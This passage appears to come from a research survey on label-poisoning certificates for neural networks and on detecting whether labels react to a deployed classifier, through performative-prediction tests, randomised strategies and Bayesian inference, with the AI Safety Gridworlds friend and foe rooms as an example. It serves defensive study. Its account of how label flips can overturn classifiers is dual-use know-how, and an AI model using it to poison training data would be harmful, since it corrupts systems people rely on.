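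Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10. For each part, they calculate how many flips would change the vote of the classifier trained on it to each other class, then find the combination with the fewest flips that would overturn the result. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the median number of certified flips was 219 with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These medians can't be compared directly with Levine and Feizi's, because the networks differ and these medians cover only correctly classified images.

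A single network trained on all the data could do better than a vote among classifiers trained on separate parts of it. On CIFAR-10, the single network kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Splitting the data makes the certificates easy to calculate, but it may also make the classifiers easier to poison, since each learns from fewer labels.

The new certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, whose training is equivalent to simpler methods such as kernel regression. For real networks they are approximations, which get closer as the layers get wider. The fastest version also requires strong regularisation, which limits the influence of any single training example and can reduce accuracy on clean data. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used an older method that tracks how far flipped labels could move the network's weights,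 but they describe its guarantees as overly loose, particularly with more than two classes.

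## How could one tell that labels are reacting to the classifier?

The attacks described so far all involve a known adversary. A classifier's owner usually has only a log of predictions and labels, and must first work out whether the labels depend on the classifier. The labels can depend on it even if nobody means harm.

Researchers use the term performative prediction for cases where deploying a model changes the data it later receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, uses D(θ) for the data distribution after deploying a model with parameters θ. In one example, a model predicts a student's success partly from the number of books at home. Families who find this out can buy more books, which changes the model's inputs.

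In a special case called outcome performativity, the prediction changes the label itself. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, write the probability that the label is 1 as *p*\*(*x*, *ŷ*), a function of the input *x* and the prediction *ŷ*. For instance, a bank may charge a higher interest rate to a customer it expects to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

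Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, model an example from German job centres. The job centre uses a model to predict which job seekers will stay unemployed for a long time, and sends those at high risk to training. With invented numbers, suppose the model flags 100 people, 80 of whom would have stayed unemployed without help, and the training gets 20 of those 80 into work. The prediction error among the 100 rises from 20% to 40%. In Ortega and Legg's terms, this environment has a negative β, even though the job centre is using the predictions as intended.

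Rodemann and colleagues treat such self-negating predictions as a min-max problem, in which the population moves within some Wasserstein distance to wherever the loss is highest. The mathematics is the same as for a hostile opponent. They also warn that, in the worst case, the training sample fulfils the predictions instead, so a trial in a few offices could make the model look better than it will be nationwide.

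The sign of β indicates only whether the labels move towards the predictions or away from them, so a positive β does not guarantee a good outcome either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes medical models that harm a group of patients when deployed but still separate good outcomes from bad ones. For example, if doctors give a patient palliative instead of curative care because a model predicts death, the patient may die because of that decision.

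### One error rate with two explanations

Suppose a filter's error on one kind of email was 5% in testing and is now 28%. In the one-email model, an adversary with λ = 2 would produce this rise, but so would a harmless change in the data that gives 28% of these emails the unusual label whatever the filter does. Running the same filter for longer would measure the 28% more precisely but would not distinguish between the two explanations.

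One can tell the two explanations apart by varying the classifier's randomness. The adversary adds λ(1 − 2*q*) to the log-odds of the unusual label, where *q* is again the probability that the classifier gives the other answer. Raising *q* from 0 to 0.25 halves this amount but has no effect on labels that changed for other reasons.

| Explanation | Labels that differ from the best guess, *q* = 0 | The same, *q* = 0.25 | Error, *q* = 0 | Error, *q* = 0.25 |
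|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary with λ = 2, usual rate 5% | 28.0% | 12.5% | 28.0% | 31.3% |
| Changed data, no reaction | 28.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 39.0% |

In the first row, the two log-odds are −0.94 and −1.94. The difference of 1 is half of λ, so λ = 2. Subtracting 2 from −0.94 gives −2.94, which corresponds to a prior of 5%. Two settings are therefore enough to recover both the adversary's strength and the usual rate. This is a calculation from the model, and nobody has measured it on a real filter.

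The owner has to compare the labels with the best guess rather than with the filter's answer, because the error rises in both rows. To do this, the owner has to log the best guess, the value of *q* and the answer for every email. *Performative Prediction* (2023) similarly stresses recording predictions during data collection, because it may otherwise be impossible to identify their effect.

Testing the model requires a third setting, because two measurements will nearly always fit some λ and some prior. With a fair coin as the third setting, the log-odds should fall to −2.94 and the labels should differ from the best guess 5% of the time. If the three log-odds don't lie on a straight line when plotted against *q*, the environment doesn't follow the model.

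This comparison would not distinguish an adversary with a fixed budget, instead of a penalty, from harmless drift. Changing a label gains the adversary less at *q* = 0.25 than at *q* = 0, but it still gains something, so the adversary uses its whole budget at both settings and its labels would differ from the best guess 28% of the time. To make this adversary change direction, the owner would have to give the unusual answer more than half the time, which would cause many more errors.

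Gower-Winter and Krempl provide a formula for the sample size. They derived it for a different comparison, but it applies to any two groups of N labels with rates *a* and *b*:

N = 3.841 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²].

The constant is the threshold of a chi-squared test at the 5% level. For rates of 28.0% and 12.5%, the formula gives 52 emails at each setting. That number is optimistic, because the average table would fall exactly on the threshold and the test would detect the adversary only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many emails.

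Weak adversaries are much harder to detect. With λ = 0.2, the two rates are 6.0% and 5.5%, so the formula gives a sample size of about 14,000 emails per setting. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for cases where the available sample is too small to detect a reaction.

### Reacting to the answer or to the strategy

Gower-Winter and Krempl's method, OPAB, tests whether labels depend on the prediction given. It assigns the predictions "spam" and "legitimate" by flipping a fair coin, so the two groups of emails are alike apart from chance. A significant difference between their labels is then evidence that the predictions caused it. Comparing the groups without random assignment wouldn't provide this evidence, because any working filter puts different emails into each group.

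Gower-Winter and Krempl found no data set built to study outcome performativity, so they adapted one from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN. For part of that data, the site had placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position made a significant difference in the men's data (*p* = 0.014) but not in the women's (*p* = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of size 100,000. Position on a page also only loosely resembles a prediction, so the case study shows that one can run the test on real data but gives little evidence of how often predictions change outcomes.

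OPAB tests for an average effect across all inputs. If predicting "spam" made the label "spam" more likely for some emails and less likely for others, the effects could cancel out. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that the test can therefore show that a setting is performative but can't show that it isn't. The test also assumes that the labels are reliable. If someone forged entries in the log after seeing each prediction, the result would be the same as if the predictions had really changed the outcomes.

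OPAB would detect nothing against Ortega and Legg's adversary, because that adversary fixes the label before the coin lands and has no reason to change labels when the coin is fair.

Ortega and Legg propose a test for the dependence that OPAB misses. Let π stand for the parameters of the owner's private strategy, such as *q*. After many rounds under different strategies, the owner estimates the mutual information

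I(π; *z* | *c*),

which measures how much π reveals about the environment's move *z* once the owner's own move *c* is known. If the environment doesn't react to the strategy, this is zero, because π can affect the labels only through *c*. If it is positive, the environment must have some way to "spy" on the strategy.

In the two-setting example, with half the emails at each value of *q*, the mutual information is 0.016 nats for the adversary and zero for the changed data. It is also zero for the job centre, where the outcome depends on the prediction a person received but not on how likely the model was to make a different one.

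A friendly environment that anticipates the strategy also gives a positive value, so the owner still has to check which way the labels move. An estimate from a finite sample will usually be slightly above zero even when the labels aren't reacting, so the owner needs a significance threshold here too.

### Learning β from experience

Mutual information reveals a reaction but doesn't measure β. Ortega and Legg's other proposal is to infer β by Bayesian updating, using the environment's best-response formula as the likelihood. If θ stands for the parameters of the environment's prior, the formula gives the probability of each move *z* for any combination of β, θ and π. An owner can combine this with Thompson sampling, a method for acting while still learning:

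1. Start with a probability distribution over β and θ.
2. Draw one pair of values from it.
3. Play the strategy that would be best if those values were true.
4. Observe the environment's move, update the distribution by Bayes' rule and return to step 2.

While the owner is uncertain, the draws vary, and so may the strategies. As the distribution narrows, the strategy settles down.

Suppose there are two hypotheses about the email: either there is an adversary with λ = 2 and the prior is 5%, or there is no adversary and the prior is 28%. At *q* = 0, both give the unusual label a probability of 28%, so data collected there can't change their relative odds. At *q* = 0.25, each usual label multiplies the odds in favour of the adversary by 1.22, and each unusual label multiplies them by 0.45. If there is an adversary, it typically takes about 43 emails at this *q* to move the odds from even to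 20 to 1 in favour of that hypothesis.

An owner who uses Thompson sampling won't necessarily run that experiment. Suppose the owner can react without penalty and plays the saddle-point strategy for each draw. Under both hypotheses, that strategy is always to give the best guess, because λ = 2 is below 2.94, where the saddle point starts to randomise. So *q* stays at 0 whichever hypothesis is drawn, and the next label is uninformative. Early draws with a larger λ would produce some randomising, but they become rare as evidence against them accumulates. An owner who plays the best commitment would use *q* = 0.08 whenever the draw was λ = 2, and would keep learning, slowly. Thompson sampling is designed to score well, so an owner who wants a diagnosis may have to vary *q* deliberately. A misjudged λ can cause many extra errors, so the diagnosis is worth some effort.

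In *Reactive bandits with attitude*, Ortega and colleagues derived the best long-run strategy for bell-shaped payoffs, which in the fully adversarial limit is the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. They then had a player learn from its own draws and rewards, using Bayesian inference with Thompson sampling. They report on their poster that the player learned the true attitude parameter very quickly and that its mixed strategy converged to the best one. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that favours the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, didn't converge to the right frequencies.

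This is good evidence that the inference works when the model is correct. But the simulation has a true β to find, whereas a real environment may follow some other rule. The method would then still return the β that fits best, even if it fits poorly.

### Three rooms with two boxes

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic, Ortega, Legg and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a test for learning agents. The agent enters one of three rooms and chooses between two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In the white room, the reward's location is random. In the green room, a "friend" predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a "foe" makes the same kind of prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose.

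The agent's best approach depends on the room: with the friend, it should pick a box and stick to it; with the foe, it should randomise; and in the white room, it should learn which box contains the reward more often. Leike and colleagues trained the agent separately in each room but required the same algorithm to do well in all three.

They tested two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, over a million steps. Both did well with the friend. Rainbow makes some random moves during training to explore, and with the foe it learned to randomise by walking into a wall until one of these moves took it left or right. This worked reasonably well at first but failed as the share of random moves fell towards 1%. A2C learned a randomised strategy and was almost optimal in all three rooms.

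Leike and colleagues ask how an agent can detect friendly and adversarial intentions, but their test measures only the agent's reward. An agent trained in one room at a time can learn to randomise without any concept of an adversary. A2C's result therefore shows that an agent can adapt to a hostile environment, but not whether it could recognise one.

The opponent is also easier to beat than Ortega and Legg's adversary, because it follows a fixed rule. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) describes a simplified version. The opponent keeps a running estimate of how often the agent chooses each box, starting at 50% each and giving more weight to recent choices. If the agent chooses box 1, the estimate for box 1 rises and the opponent puts the next reward in box 2. Against it, an agent that alternates between the boxes wins every round after the first.

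Later work exploits this by giving the agent an explicit model of its opponent. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) finds that this improves on standard Q-learning, which treats the rewards as part of a fixed environment. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) uses a version in which one box gives +50 and the other −50, so random choices score 0 on average. An agent that modelled the opponent as an adaptive player scored around 40. These agents assume from the start that somebody else is choosing where the reward goes, so they too make no attempt to detect an opponent.

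### What has to stay the same

Ortega and Legg's game has a single round. They note that learning from repeated rounds needs further assumptions, such as stationarity, which here means that β and the environment's prior stay fixed while the owner collects data.

Suppose the owner uses *q* = 0 in January and *q* = 0.25 in February. If the emails become easier to classify in February, the labels will differ from the best guess less often, and the owner will wrongly attribute the improvement to an adversary. Choosing the setting at random for each email would remove this problem but may also hide the adversary. An adversary that learns only from past experience would know the average *q* of 0.125 but not the setting for the next email. With λ = 2 and a prior of 5%, the labels would then differ from the best guess 19.1% of the time at both settings, and the owner would find no reaction.

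A compromise is to keep each setting long enough for the environment to learn it, and to switch between settings many times in random order. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) use a related method to detect changes that the model causes in data streams. Ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish these from other changes. The method divides the range of a feature into regions, forces a prediction for each region and swaps the predictions after a fixed number of inputs. It then compares how the density of inputs changes where the forced prediction was right and where it was wrong. In the paper's simulations, longer periods between swaps made detection more likely.

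The method isn't ready to be used for detecting changed labels. It tests for changes in how often inputs occur, and its main experiments used self-fulfilling predictions. Its false detection rate ranged from 0% to 20%, even though the significance threshold was 1%.

Switching back and forth helps only if outside changes don't follow the same schedule. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models data that shift partly in response to the deployed model and partly for outside reasons, and the weight between the two can change from round to round. If the weight and the outside shift can both change freely, a rise in error could come from either. A deliberate adversary that recognised the experiment could also leave the labels alone until it was over.

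Delayed labels make this slower. A spam filter's owner may hear about a mistake within hours, but a job centre has to wait months to learn whether somebody has stayed unemployed. Each setting then has to run for months, and β and the prior have to stay constant throughout.
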